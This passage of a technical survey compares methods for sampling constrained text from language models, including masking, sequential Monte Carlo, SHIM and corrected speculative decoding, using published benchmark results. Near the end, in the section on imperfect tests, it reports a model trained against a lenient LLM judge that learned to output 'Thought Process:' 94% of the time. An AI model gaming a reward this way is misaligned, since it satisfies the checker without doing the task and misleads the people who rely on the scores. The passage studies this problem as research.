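One of the listed settings, top-p sampling at 0.9, also conflicts with the convergence proof, which requires the masked sampler to give every valid text some probability. Top-p sampling at 0.9 draws each token from the smallest set of likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. In the A/B example, A alone holds 90%, so the sampler would never propose B and the chain would always return A. With this setting, a chain can at most converge to the part of the target that the truncated sampler covers.

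### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects partial texts as they grow, whereas ASAp and the Markov chains compute their corrections from complete texts. Lew and colleagues applied this method to steering language models in 2023. The program keeps N partial texts, called particles, and extends each by one token sampled under the mask. It multiplies each particle's weight by M(y), the share of probability that the mask kept. It then draws N particles from the current ones, with probability proportional to weight, and resets the weights to be equal. This step tends to copy particles with large weights and drop those with small weights.

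Suppose a text has ten lines, and at each line masking is equally likely to produce a natural continuation or a forced one. Half the probability remains after masking in the natural case, and only 5% in the forced case. The target distribution then makes each line natural ten times out of eleven, so all ten lines are natural in 39% of texts. Masking produces such a text about once in a thousand attempts, so weighting complete texts would require thousands of draws. With resampling after every line, about half of the new lines are natural before each resampling step and about 91% are natural after it. A hundred particles are enough to keep these proportions roughly right.

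Resampling reduces variety because copies of a particle share the same beginning. If we return one text from the final set, its distribution approaches g as N grows, but only approximates g for any fixed N.

The shares that have survived so far can also be a poor guide to the rest of the text. In the A/B example, the mask removes nothing at the first token, so A and B have equal weights at that point. A look-ahead function ψ(y) can supply the missing information. It estimates how promising a prefix is, and for a finished text it equals b(x). When the program extends y by the token v, it multiplies the weight by

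a(v | y) ψ(yv) / [s(v | y) ψ(y)]

With masking and ψ = 1 for unfinished texts, this is M(y) again. Over a whole text, the intermediate values of ψ cancel, and the product is a(x)b(x)/s(x) divided by the starting value of ψ, which is the same for every text. A poor ψ therefore makes the sampler less efficient but doesn't change the distribution it approaches as N grows. If a sampler instead only multiplies next-token probabilities by an estimate of h, errors in the ratios of those estimates remain in its output distribution.

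The best look-ahead function is future validity, ψ = h. With it, the first resampling turns nine particles that start with A and one that starts with B into about one that starts with A and nine that start with B. The program still can't recover if no particle started with B, unless it also uses ψ to choose tokens. If it chooses tokens by the exact rule, all weights are 1 and a single particle is enough.

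Zhao and colleagues (2024) call such functions twists and train them for each target, in a method known as twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Dang and colleagues combine sequential Monte Carlo with look-ahead from a hidden Markov model.

*GrammarRL* compared sequential Monte Carlo with greedy decoding. The sampler used ten particles and built the grammar into the proposal. It also ran checks on the particles that required more computation, such as whether the output was faithful to the source text. On one task, Gloss, the sampler scored 0.236, compared with 0.339 for greedy decoding. The extra checks changed the target distribution, so these scores don't show how close the sampler came to g.

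### Testing fewer tokens

Masking itself is slow when the constraint takes a long time to check, because the program may have to test every token in the vocabulary at every step. Adaptive weighted rejection sampling, which Lipkin and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids most of these tests. The program draws a token from the base model and tests only that token. If the constraint forbids it, the program removes it, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws again. The first allowed token has exactly the same distribution as a token drawn with masking.

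If the allowed tokens hold half the probability, finding one takes at most two tests on average, compared with 50,000 to test every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary. It takes more tests when the allowed tokens are improbable, but the program never tests the same token twice.

The result has the same bias as masking. Correcting it requires the weight M(y), which the program can no longer compute by adding up the probabilities of the allowed tokens but can estimate from the draws. One simple method is to put rejected tokens back and keep drawing until a second allowed token appears. If that takes n draws, the estimate is 1/(n − 1), whose expected value is M(y). When the allowed tokens have half the probability, this takes four draws on average.

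Sequential Monte Carlo still approaches g with such estimated weights because their errors average out over many particles, though it may need more particles. Lipkin and colleagues' method uses weights of this kind and also removes rejected tokens. Each step takes less computation, but a batch can still have too few particles to include a B text, in which case the method can't return one.

### Reading the parser's state

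Özgü and colleagues train a small model called SHIM to estimate future validity from information that masking software already has. A parser tracks the grammatical structure of the text so far, and a lexer tracks progress within the current word or symbol. For example, after the letters "bv" in one of their grammars, the parser has not yet received a complete operator, but the lexer has narrowed the options to "bvand", "bvlshr" and "bvor".

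SHIM takes the parser state, the lexer state and a candidate token, and predicts the probability that the base model would go on to complete a valid text. To train it, Özgü and colleagues drew 1,000 texts per grammar from the base model without a mask. They labelled every token in a text with 1 if the finished text was valid and 0 if not. During generation, the program multiplies each allowed token's probability by SHIM's prediction and rescales the results to sum to 1.

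In the earlier example with 17 valid strings and a uniform base model, the correct factors for the first digit are 1/16 for 0 and 1 for 1. These factors reduce the probability of 00000 from 1/2 to 1/17, and no later digit needs a correction. For a real language model, two prefixes can leave the parser and lexer in the same state even though the model would continue them differently. SHIM gives a candidate token the same factor after both prefixes, so some error remains however much training data it has. Its outputs are still valid, because it only reweights tokens that the mask allows.

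The main test used Mistral-7B-Instruct and 14 grammars for formulas over four-bit numbers. Özgü and colleagues compared SHIM with Syncode, a standard masking program, and with ASAp, which they stopped after 100 samples per grammar because it required so much computation. The table gives the averages over the 14 grammars.

| Method | KL(g‖s), estimated | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking (Syncode) | 0.165 | 2.97 |
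| ASAp, 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, logistic regression on the next token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

The logistic regression was better than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars. ASAp was worse than masking on 11 of them, which fits the slow convergence that Park and colleagues reported. SHIM with logistic regression was even faster than masking, probably because it avoided tokens that force the model into long completions.

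These estimates are more informative than KL(ŝ‖a) because they use the exact probabilities that the base model and the sampler give to the same texts. But those texts are only the valid ones among 1,000 draws from the base model. The calculation rescales both distributions to sum to one over this set, so it misses any probability that a sampler gives to valid texts outside it.

The loss can be large. Suppose we replace the valid A text in our example with 1,000 equally likely texts that have the same total probability. A thousand draws from the base model would contain about nine of them, along with the B text. If we restrict the comparison to this set, masking appears to be 0.07 nats from the target, but the true divergence is 1.80 nats. The ranking of the methods may well be right, but the true distances could be much greater than those in the table.

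The logistic regression improved on masking in three of four database queries, a harder test with larger vocabularies. On the fourth, the only query that joined two tables, its divergence was 0.375, compared with 0.251 for masking. With the full grammar for database queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce a single text, while SHIM took three to four seconds.

SHIM also needs a base model that satisfies the constraint reasonably often. Of 1,000 training texts, about four would be valid for the SQLite scripts, and almost certainly none would be for the bracket task with Qwen3-8B.

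### Correcting speculative decoding

Speculative decoding with a mask has the same bias as masking alone. Nie and colleagues correct this by changing the distribution that the large model enforces when it checks the draft. Let d(v | y) be the probability that the draft proposes token v. The program accepts v with probability

min{1, g(v | y) / d(v | y)}

and after a rejection draws a token with probability proportional to g(v | y) − d(v | y), counting negative differences as zero. In the A/B example, a masked draft proposes A 90% of the time. The program accepts A about one time in ten, always accepts B and replaces every rejected A with B. The output starts with A 9% of the time, as it should.

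The acceptance step has to follow this rule exactly. In an earlier version, Nie and colleagues accepted a draft token whenever it matched a token drawn independently from the corrected distribution. If the program draws a fresh token from that distribution after each mismatch, A's share in our example becomes 16% instead of 9%, even with exact values of h.

The experiments tested the corrected method on Qwen3-8B with five JSON formats that have few enough valid strings to compute h and g exactly. A separate draft model proposed the tokens, and each method produced 10,000 texts per format.

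| JSON format | Valid strings | Distance from g with masking | Distance with exact h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 3 | 0.180 | 0.011 |
| Type and value | 4 | 0.429 | 0.031 |
| Action and target | 18 | 0.216 | 0.013 |
| Method and path | 24 | 0.576 | 0.014 |
| Flag and code | 2,000 | 0.283 | 0.062 |

The distances are total variation distances. Much of the 0.062 in the last row is probably sampling noise, since 10,000 samples are few for 2,000 strings. Over the first four formats, speed fell from 91.7 to 81.1 tokens per second. In the status format, the value "error" has a probability of 8.8% under the target distribution. Masking returned it 26.8% of the time, and the corrected sampler 7.9%. With masking, a program that reacts to such errors would have been triggered about three times as often as it should have been.

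Exact values of h can sometimes be computed even when there are many valid texts. Nie and colleagues also considered binary strings of length 30 with at most 15 ones, using a base model that independently makes each digit a 1 with probability 0.7. There are about 614 million valid strings, but the program only needs to track the position and the number of ones so far, which takes 496 states. Masking uses up the allowed ones too early and ends up at a total variation distance of 0.91 from the target. The exact correction lowers the probability of starting with 1 from 0.70 to 0.48 and removes the error. This is possible because the base model is so simple, whereas for Qwen3-8B, h depends on the whole prefix.

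When exact values are unavailable, the sampler needs estimates. Nie and colleagues compared several on balanced brackets with a toy base model:

| Estimate of h | Distance from g | Extra model evaluations per token |
|---|---|---|
| None (masking) | 0.418 | 0 |
| One-step look-ahead, reusing current probabilities | 0.359 | 0 |
| Four random continuations per candidate | 0.047 | 43 |
| Eight random continuations per candidate | 0.018 | 86 |
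| Exact | 0.014 | 0, after computing a table in advance |

The one-step estimate adds up the probabilities of the tokens allowed after the candidate, but uses the model's probabilities from before the candidate. In another toy test, it slightly increased the distance on three of four JSON formats, because a single token in these formats can change which continuations are likely.

Random continuations work much better, but only because the average future validity in this toy model was 0.47. For the much rarer "amazing" constraint, there would be a 98% chance that all eight continuations from the start fail.

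Nie and colleagues also trained a network to predict h from features of the grammar and the model's probabilities. With Qwen3-8B, it reduced the average distance on eight new JSON formats only slightly, from 0.547 to 0.525. SHIM's larger gains came from training on each grammar separately, so a correction learned on some grammars may transfer poorly to others.

Nie and colleagues also ran the correction with a standard grammar engine on ordinary JSON formats, which can contain free text. Estimating h properly for the four most likely candidates reduced speed from 87 to 61 tokens per second. They didn't measure the distance from g because nobody could list all the valid texts for these formats.

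In their bracket test with Qwen3-8B, nearly all of the target's probability was on the empty text, which counts as balanced. Masking almost always produced some brackets, which is why its distance from the target was nearly 1. The exact correction removed this distance, so it would almost always return the empty text. A user who wanted brackets would have to exclude the empty text in the constraint.

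### Guarantees and costs compared

All of these methods can guarantee valid outputs when the masked text ends within the length limit. They differ in whether more computation removes the remaining error.

| Method | When it matches g | Cost of an output | How researchers measured its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAp | In the limit of many earlier samples | One masked text, plus updates that can become very slow | KL(ŝ‖a) and averages, from 2,000 samples |
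| Metropolis–Hastings | In the limit of many steps | Up to k + 1 masked texts for k steps | KL(ŝ‖a), from 100 outputs |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | In the limit of many particles | N texts in parallel | Task scores in *GrammarRL* |
| SHIM | Not guaranteed | About one masked text, after training on 1,000 texts per grammar | KL(g‖s) over sampled valid texts |
| Speculative decoding with exact h | Always | Slightly more than one masked text, after computing h for every prefix | Total variation distance, with up to 2,000 valid strings |

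The strongest measurements come from problems small enough to list every valid string. Total variation distance over the complete list captures any error in the sampler's distribution, but it can be computed only when a program could also draw directly from the list. The results for Markov chains cover more realistic grammars with a weaker measure.

The published figures aren't enough to rank the methods. SHIM's divergence was four to five times lower than masking's and Restart's was five times lower, but the studies used different models and measures. Özgü and colleagues found Metropolis–Hastings 2.4 to 20 times slower than SHIM per valid text on their own tasks, but they didn't compare how close the two methods came to the target distribution.

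Rejection sampling from the base model would have been a useful baseline in that study. Özgü and colleagues had to draw valid texts from the base model both to train SHIM and to estimate the target, and those texts are exact samples from g. An unmasked text took 3.4 seconds on average. If one in five were valid, an exact sample would take 17 seconds, about the same as an ASAp sample. SHIM would still be much faster, but anyone who needed only a few hundred texts could use the valid ones from the base model, which need no correction.

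SHIM could also supply the proposals for a Markov chain or the look-ahead function for sequential Monte Carlo. Either method would remove SHIM's remaining error in the limit of many steps or particles, and should need fewer of them than it does with plain masking.

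## Whether closer samples do better on tasks

A sampler closer to the target distribution g does not always do better on a task. In the A/B example, if a task accepts only the valid A text as correct, token masking succeeds 90% of the time and an exact sampler 9%. If the correct answer is B, masking succeeds 10% of the time and the exact sampler 91%. Getting closer to g improves results only if the base model's relative probabilities for valid texts match how the task scores them.

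Task scores therefore test whether g is a useful target, but they can't establish that a sampler is close to g. A sampler that is close to g will, however, score about the same as exact sampling from g. If its total variation distance from g is d, its success rate on any pass-or-fail task differs from that of exact sampling by at most d. For example, a sampler within 0.01 of g will score within one percentage point of exact sampling, whether g scores well or badly.

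### Test inputs for fuzzing

Fuzzing needs many different valid inputs, so the proportions among them should matter. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues took 100 starting inputs from each sampler and gave them to AFL++, a fuzzer that mutates inputs and runs the results on the software under test. The targets were SQLite and libxml2, a library that reads XML files. After one hour, they measured branch coverage, the share of the software's branches that had run at least once, and averaged it over five runs.

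| Source of the starting inputs | SQLite coverage | XML coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random text from the grammar, no language model | 25.0% | 8.5% |
| Token masking | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| ASAp | 29.9% | 11.1% |
| Restart chain, ten steps | 32.4% | 12.0% |
| Uniform chain, ten steps | 32.9% | 12.2% |
| Priority chain, ten steps | 33.7% | 12.8% |

The figures for ASAp come from the paper's main text, but its appendix gives 28.7% and 10.7%, which would put ASAp almost level with masking. The Markov chains, which start from a masked text and repeatedly regenerate part or all of it, did better than ASAp and masking whichever figures are used.

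Longer chains also did better. With Priority, SQLite coverage was 30.0% after two steps, 32.7% after five and 33.7% after ten, and the other two versions also improved with more steps. This is the best evidence in the experiment that closeness helps, because a chain's total variation distance from its limit never increases with more steps. We therefore know which of these samplers is closer without estimating a divergence.

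Among the three chains, however, lower KL divergence went with lower coverage. Restart had the lowest measured values of both, and Priority had the highest. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that Priority may be better at exploring variants of the same output, which exercise more branches.

The measure could also be responsible, because KL(ŝ‖a) favours samplers whose texts are probable under the base model. Restart may have returned more conventional scripts, which reach less of the code, without sampling closer to g. The gap in coverage is small, and each method supplied only one set of 100 inputs. The five runs measure how much the fuzzer's results vary on the same inputs, but not how much they would change with another set.

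The distribution g may also not be the best one for this purpose. A second script that resembles the first adds little to a fuzz test, so sampling from a distribution that gives unusual scripts more probability than g does might reach more code.

A set of exact samples would help to separate these explanations. At the base model's success rate on the SQLite scripts, rejection sampling would need about 25,000 draws to produce 100 of them. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues excluded rejection sampling as impractical, which it is for routine use, but a single batch would have shown how much coverage samples from g achieve and whether Priority's coverage was higher or lower.

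The experiment doesn't compare the methods at equal running time either. In the time Restart takes to produce 100 starting inputs with ten steps each, masking could have produced about 1,100, and the larger set might have narrowed the gap.

### Code, queries, plans and molecules

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, tested several samplers on four tasks:

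- stating the goal of a planning problem in a formal language
- writing Python code for data analysis
- turning questions into SQL database queries
- writing drug-like molecules in a text notation

Every task except Python used Llama 3.1 8B and had a grammar for masking. Python used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Sequential Monte Carlo extended ten partial texts in parallel and copied the promising ones. The score was the expected result of drawing one output from the weighted texts, which suits a comparison of distributions better than picking the best text.

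The first comparison uses only the grammar as the constraint, so every method except the base model aims at the same g.

| Sampler | Planning goals | Molecules | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.531 |
| Token masking | 0.086 | 0.189 | 0.559 |
| Masking with importance weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.597 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 0.401 | 0.205 | 0.596 |

Using importance weights to correct the bias from masking raised the SQL score by about four points and the molecule score by a similar amount, but made no significant difference for planning goals. Loula and colleagues call these gains modest and suggest that masking may distort the distribution less in such tasks than in ordinary prose.

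In theory, a grammar should help on tasks like SQL. A query with a syntax error can't be correct, so every correct answer passes the constraint, assuming the grammar covers all the SQL the task needs. Masking never lowers the probability of a valid text, so masked generation should be at least as accurate as the base model, except for texts that reach the length limit. Under g, the probability of a correct answer is the base model's probability divided by Z, so it is also at least as high as the base model's. If Z were the same for every question, a score of 0.597 under g would mean that the base model writes valid SQL about 89% of the time.

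In the planning result, the scores for importance weighting and sequential Monte Carlo moved further apart as the number of partial texts grew. With 5, 10 and 50 texts, importance weighting scored 0.106, 0.083 and 0.069, while sequential Monte Carlo scored 0.310, 0.401 and 0.595. Both methods should approach the accuracy of g as the number of texts grows, so at least one of them must still be far from g.

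The base model was right 6.3% of the time, so accuracy under g would be 0.595 if the base model wrote a valid goal about 11% of the time, and 0.069 if it did so about 91% of the time. These figures again assume the same Z for every problem. Counting the valid goals in a batch of unmasked outputs would therefore give a good idea of which method is closer to g, and whether the large gain from sequential Monte Carlo is related to closeness.

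#### Adding a second check

Each task also had a check that was too slow to run on every candidate token. For planning, the check simulated the plan and tested whether it reached the stated goal. For Python, the check ran the unfinished code on the task's test case and looked for errors. The other two checks tested whether the columns in a query belonged to the right tables and whether a partial molecule was chemically possible.

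These checks produced many of the largest gains, but they also change the target to texts that pass both the grammar and the check. With Llama 3.2 1B, for example, the full method scored 0.517 on molecules, while masking with the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.189. This result is useful to anyone who has such a check, but it mainly shows the value of a better constraint. The Python check also uses the test cases that determine the final score, but only to detect errors.

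Testing whether closeness explains accuracy requires comparing samplers with the same target. Loula and colleagues made this comparison with all the checks in place. They used 100 runs of each sampler on one representative problem per task to estimate how the samplers' KL(s‖g) differed. The table shows these estimates beside the change in score over the whole task.

| Addition to the sampler | Task | Significantly closer to the target? | Score before → after |
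|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | Planning goals | yes | 0.289 → 0.257 |
| Importance weights | Molecules | yes | 0.392 → 0.404 |
| Importance weights | SQL | yes | 0.581 → 0.618 |
| Resampling | Planning goals | yes | 0.257 → 0.419 |
| Resampling | Molecules | no | 0.404 → 0.577 |
| Resampling | Python | yes | 0.346 → 0.407 |
| Resampling | SQL | no | 0.618 → 0.620 |

The two sets of results agree only partly, though Loula and colleagues describe them as consistent and take them as support for the probabilistic approach. In three of the seven rows, a sampler either came closer without a clear gain in score or gained without coming closer. The largest gain, for molecules, came without a significant change in divergence. One problem per task may be too few to represent the rest, so these results don't refute the explanation or do much to confirm it.

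For molecules, the correlation between an output's weight and its score was 0.22 with the grammar alone and 0.83 with the full method. For SQL, it was about 0.8 in both cases. This tests the target distribution more than the sampler, because it measures whether outputs with more probability under the target also score higher.

### Output formats and reasoning

Many programs need a model's answer in a format such as JSON, even when the question requires reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that strict formats can hurt reasoning but help with classification. Models that answered in ordinary language and then converted the answer to the required format scored almost the same as when they left it in ordinary language. On one medical classification dataset, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored substantially higher with a JSON mode.

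Later papers differ on how general the harm is and what causes it. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis from the same year that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. This suggests that differences between the conditions other than format may explain some earlier results.

Requiring JSON output could reduce accuracy in three ways. Asking for JSON changes the prompt, and therefore the base model's distribution over answers. The constraint may exclude texts in which the model reasons well. Masking may then distort the relative probabilities of the remaining texts, which is the only one of the three that is a sampling error.

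A constraint can lower accuracy even when the sampler is exact. Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question with written working 95% of the time and is right in 90% of those cases. The other 5% of its answers are bare numbers, and 40% of them are right. If the constraint allows only bare numbers, exact samples from g are right 40% of the time. Since the sampling is already exact, accuracy can't be raised by improving the sampler, though it can be raised by changing the constraint to allow written working.

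In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format in the prompt from the effect of enforcing it by masking. They gave ten models questions in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. In some runs they only asked for the format, and in others they also enforced it. Both kinds of run used the same models and questions, so differences in models or questions can't explain the results.

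For the six models with public weights, the averages were:

| Condition | Valid format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No format requested | not applicable | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced by masking | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Most of the loss came from requesting the format. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and 36 of those effects were already present without masking. Outputs with an invalid format were still searched for an answer, so unreadable answers alone don't explain the loss.

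The small gap between the last two rows doesn't strictly imply a limit on what corrected masking could recover, though Lee and colleagues conclude that it does. The unmasked runs with a format request measure the accuracy of the base model, including its invalid outputs, rather than the accuracy of g. If 55.7% of outputs are valid and 57.3% are correct, anywhere from 23% to 100% of the valid outputs could be correct.

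Lee and colleagues also report that models with valid outputs lost as much accuracy as models without them, so the accuracy of the valid outputs is probably much nearer the average. But Lee and colleagues could have estimated the accuracy of g directly by rejection sampling. With more than half of the outputs valid, this would take little compute on most questions, and it would have separated the accuracy lost to the constraint from the accuracy lost to masking.

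#### Letting the model reason first

Separating reasoning from formatting did help. When a model first answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second step, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of the 72 combinations and fell significantly in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before the formatted answer gave a larger average gain of 9.2 points, but accuracy fell significantly in 11 combinations.

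Both methods let the model work without having to follow the format, and a grammar can do the same. *Capacity, Not Format* describes CRANE, a 2025 method that adds rules to a restrictive grammar so that the model can reason before it gives the constrained answer. This changes the target distribution by replacing a constraint that excludes most good answers with one that admits them.

Three of the four commercial models in the study lost little or no accuracy when asked for a particular format, and sometimes became more accurate. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the developers trained them for this, and four models from three companies are too few to generalise from. The open-weight models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

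#### Enforcement in deployed systems

Lee and colleagues list OpenAI's structured outputs, vLLM, Outlines and Guidance among the major systems with built-in support for masking. For the Anthropic and xAI models they tested, enforcement was available only for JSON. They describe JSONSchemaBench, a 2025 benchmark for structured output, as testing whether outputs are valid, which is different from testing whether they occur in the right proportions.

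In their own runs, only 96.2% of JSON outputs and 81.4% of LaTeX outputs were valid with masking. A token limit that cuts off unfinished texts would explain such failures.

On mathematics problems in XML, the commercial model GPT-5.4 nano was right about 86% of the time when it was only asked for the format and about 30% when the interface also enforced it. With enforcement, it began to return placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem, instead of answers. Enforcing JSON caused no such loss of accuracy. Lee and colleagues think the developers trained the model for enforced JSON and that this training did not carry over to other grammars.

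The total variation distance between the base model and its masked version is 1 − Z, the share of unmasked outputs that are invalid. Masking can therefore change accuracy by at most that share. If the interface used ordinary masking, the 57-point fall means that at least 57% of the unmasked XML outputs broke the grammar, even though most of them contained the right answer. If fewer outputs broke the grammar, the interface must have changed something besides the mask.

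By the same calculation, masking could have changed the average accuracy of the models with public weights by up to 44 points, because 44% of their unmasked outputs were invalid. The actual change was 1.6 points. For most of these questions, the model could evidently satisfy the grammar without changing its answer.

### Training for the task

If the task score matters more than matching g, one can train for the score instead. *GrammarRL* does this with reinforcement learning under a mask. The model generates several valid outputs for each input, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The reward has two parts, both computed by the original model, so the method needs no reference answers. The first part is the average log-probability of the output given the input. The second is the average log-probability of the input given the output, which is higher when the output preserves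 more of the input's content.

The tasks were translating English into glosses (written labels for signs in a sign language), classifying scientific abstracts, and finding names in sentences. One gloss example shows masking causing the same problem on a real model as in the A/B example. Greedy decoding began with "THE", to which the model gave a probability of 0.82. But the grammar allowed only complete glosses that begin with those letters, so the output had to continue as "THEREFORE-DESC", through tokens to which the model gave almost no probability.

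Searching for a more probable output did not solve the problem. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable one it finds, avoided "THEREFORE-DESC" but replaced three content words with the generic gloss "X". Its output had an average log-probability of −1.02 per token, close to the correct translation's −0.98, but scored 11 out of 100 for overlap with the reference. The greedy output scored 57 and the trained model scored 80. The base model's probabilities for valid texts were a poor guide to quality here, so an accurate sample from g might not have been a good translation either.

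The table gives results for Llama 3.2 1B. The last column of costs counts generation only and leaves out training.

| Method | Glosses | Abstracts | Names | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding with a mask | 0.339 | 0.388 | 0.434 | 1 |
| Beam search with a mask | 0.380 | 0.386 | 0.586 | 3 |
| Importance sampling with the second reward | 0.302 | 0.442 | 0.511 | 10 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with task checks | 0.236 | not tested | 0.578 | 10 |
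| *GrammarRL*, standard setting | 0.554 | 0.400 | 0.577 | 1 |

Across three model sizes, training improved on greedy decoding by 9.8 points on average and never lowered scores in the standard setting. Other methods sometimes did better. On names, beam search with the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.857, compared with 0.787 for the trained model. On abstracts, importance sampling beat training for the smallest model.

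Both sampling methods had an additional score in their target, so these comparisons do not test g. Both also returned the output with the most total weight among ten samples. A sampler could approximate its target perfectly and still score worse under this procedure, because the most probable output need not be the best one. No row gives the score of an ordinary sample from g.

Training for a reward can also cause errors. With only the first reward, the model wrongly left 23.7% of the name fields empty, compared with 8.6% before training. An empty field is valid and probable, but useless when a name is needed. With only the second reward, that figure fell to 2.1%, but the overall score was lower than with the first, probably because the model filled fields with wrong names. The best mixture of the two rewards differed between tasks.

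Each new grammar requires another training run, which took about 5 to 18 hours on one H100 GPU. The researchers trained each configuration once, so the reported variation comes from the choice of test examples and does not include differences between training runs.

Greedy decoding from a trained model suits tasks that need one good answer per input, but it would be useless for fuzzing. *GrammarRL* suggests using the trained model as the proposal for a sampler that corrects towards the original target. The sampler might need fewer samples if the proposal already favours good valid texts, but training could also make some valid texts so rare that a small batch would miss them.

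## What the target distribution can and cannot control

If a sampler's outputs follow the target distribution g exactly, every output passes the constraint b, and any two valid texts keep the relative probabilities they have under the base model a. Any remaining faults come from b, from a, or from the choice of KL divergence as the measure of closeness.

### Imperfect tests

Requirements such as politeness or correctness rarely have an exact test, so a classifier, a set of unit tests or another language model has to serve as b. Suppose 0.1% of the base model's outputs have a wanted property. A classifier accepts 95% of the texts that have it (its sensitivity) and 1% of the texts that lack it (its false-positive rate). A million outputs then divide as follows:

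| | Have the property | Lack the property |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's outputs | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Accepted by the classifier | 950 | 9,990 |

Exact sampling draws from the 10,940 accepted texts in their original proportions. Its satisfaction rate is 100%, but only 950/10,940 = 8.7% of its outputs have the property, which is 87 times the base rate.

More computation doesn't raise this ceiling. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for a program that draws N candidates and returns one of the accepted ones at random. The program's chance of success is the share of accepted texts that are right, multiplied by the chance that at least one candidate passes. In the example, this is 5.8% with 100 candidates and 8.7% with either 1,000 or a million.

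The ceiling depends heavily on the base rate. Passing the test multiplies the odds that a text has the property by the ratio of the test's sensitivity to its false-positive rate, which is 95 here. If 10% of the base model's outputs had the property, 91% of the accepted ones would. Removing a rare fault is also much easier than producing a rare quality. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a filter that misses 5% of those will bring the harmful share of accepted outputs down to 0.05%, assuming it wrongly rejects 1% of the harmless ones.

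Many real tests have higher error rates than this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of the tests that developers use in reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If a model is right 10% of the time, sampling exactly from the answers that the second checker accepts would give a correct answer about 22% of the time. Even a proof checker certifies only the formal statement it receives, which may not express the intended problem.

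Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how accurate resampling can get on code. They drew at least 200 programs per problem from each model on the programming benchmark HumanEval. The benchmark's original unit tests served as the constraint, and a much larger set of tests determined which programs were correct. The share of correct programs among those that pass the original tests is the accuracy of g, which resampling can't exceed with any amount of compute. For several weaker models, this share was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. Among the programs that passed the original tests, the incorrect ones also followed naming and layout instructions less well than the correct ones.

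They then assigned a penalty to returning a wrong program. The best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even when the attempts were not penalized, because problems that need many attempts are harder and their passing programs are more often wrong. With a high enough penalty, the best number for a weak model was zero. When wrong programs are penalized in this way, a user does better by giving up early than by sampling from g on every problem.

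A stronger base model raises the best achievable accuracy, but it can also make the test less reliable. Stroebl and colleagues found that as models improved, a smaller share of the accepted programs were wrong. But a larger share of the wrong answers can pass at the same time. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. Both can happen because a strong model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are harder to detect.

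### Stricter thresholds and second opinions

A better test would raise the share of good outputs, but in the first example, raising it from 8.7% to 90% at the same sensitivity would require a false-positive rate of about one in 9,500. A stricter threshold can lower the false-positive rate, but it usually lowers the sensitivity too. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned safety classifier found only 40.0% of its target cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. When the classifier reasoned before deciding, it found only 13.8% at the same false-positive rate, although its overall accuracy improved.

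A stricter target also takes more computation to sample from. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) used a toxicity classifier to define a deliberately difficult target for stories that begin "Once upon a time". As the researchers gave the classifier's score more influence, the target shifted towards toxic stories that the base model rarely writes, and rejection sampling accepted far fewer draws.

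A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. Adding an independent classifier with the same error rates would raise the share of good outputs from 8.7% to 90%, but one that makes exactly the same mistakes would leave it at 8.7%. Language model judges are often closer to the second case. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 got past at least six of eight judges. A majority vote over more judge calls lowers the ceiling when it multiplies the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones. This happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

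People can do the second check. In the example, a reviewer using the classifier would read about 12 accepted texts for each one with the property, instead of 1,000 unfiltered texts. Human review is practical for a short list of slogans but not for a chatbot's live replies.

An imperfect test also does less damage under g than under direct optimisation. If a judge wrongly approves a text, g multiplies that text's probability by 1/Z, the same factor as for every valid text. When half of the base model's outputs pass, the probability doubles. Training to maximise the judge's approval doesn't limit the increase to this factor. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge tended to approve answers that opened with generic reasoning phrases, and 94% of the outputs from a model trained against that judge were "Thought Process:".

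Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, found a similar problem in a model that writes reviews from a numerical code for attributes such as sentiment and cuisine. They adjusted the code until the model's built-in classifiers assigned it the right labels. The finished reviews matched the requested attributes only about as often as chance, because the adjusted codes were three to seven times farther from the codes of real reviews than codes that worked. Adding a penalty for leaving the region of real reviews' codes raised accuracy from about 43% to 57% with GPT-2. The classifiers score the code rather than the finished text, so this is only an analogy to sampling from g, but it illustrates why staying close to a familiar distribution helps when the test is unreliable.

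### Errors and biases of the base model

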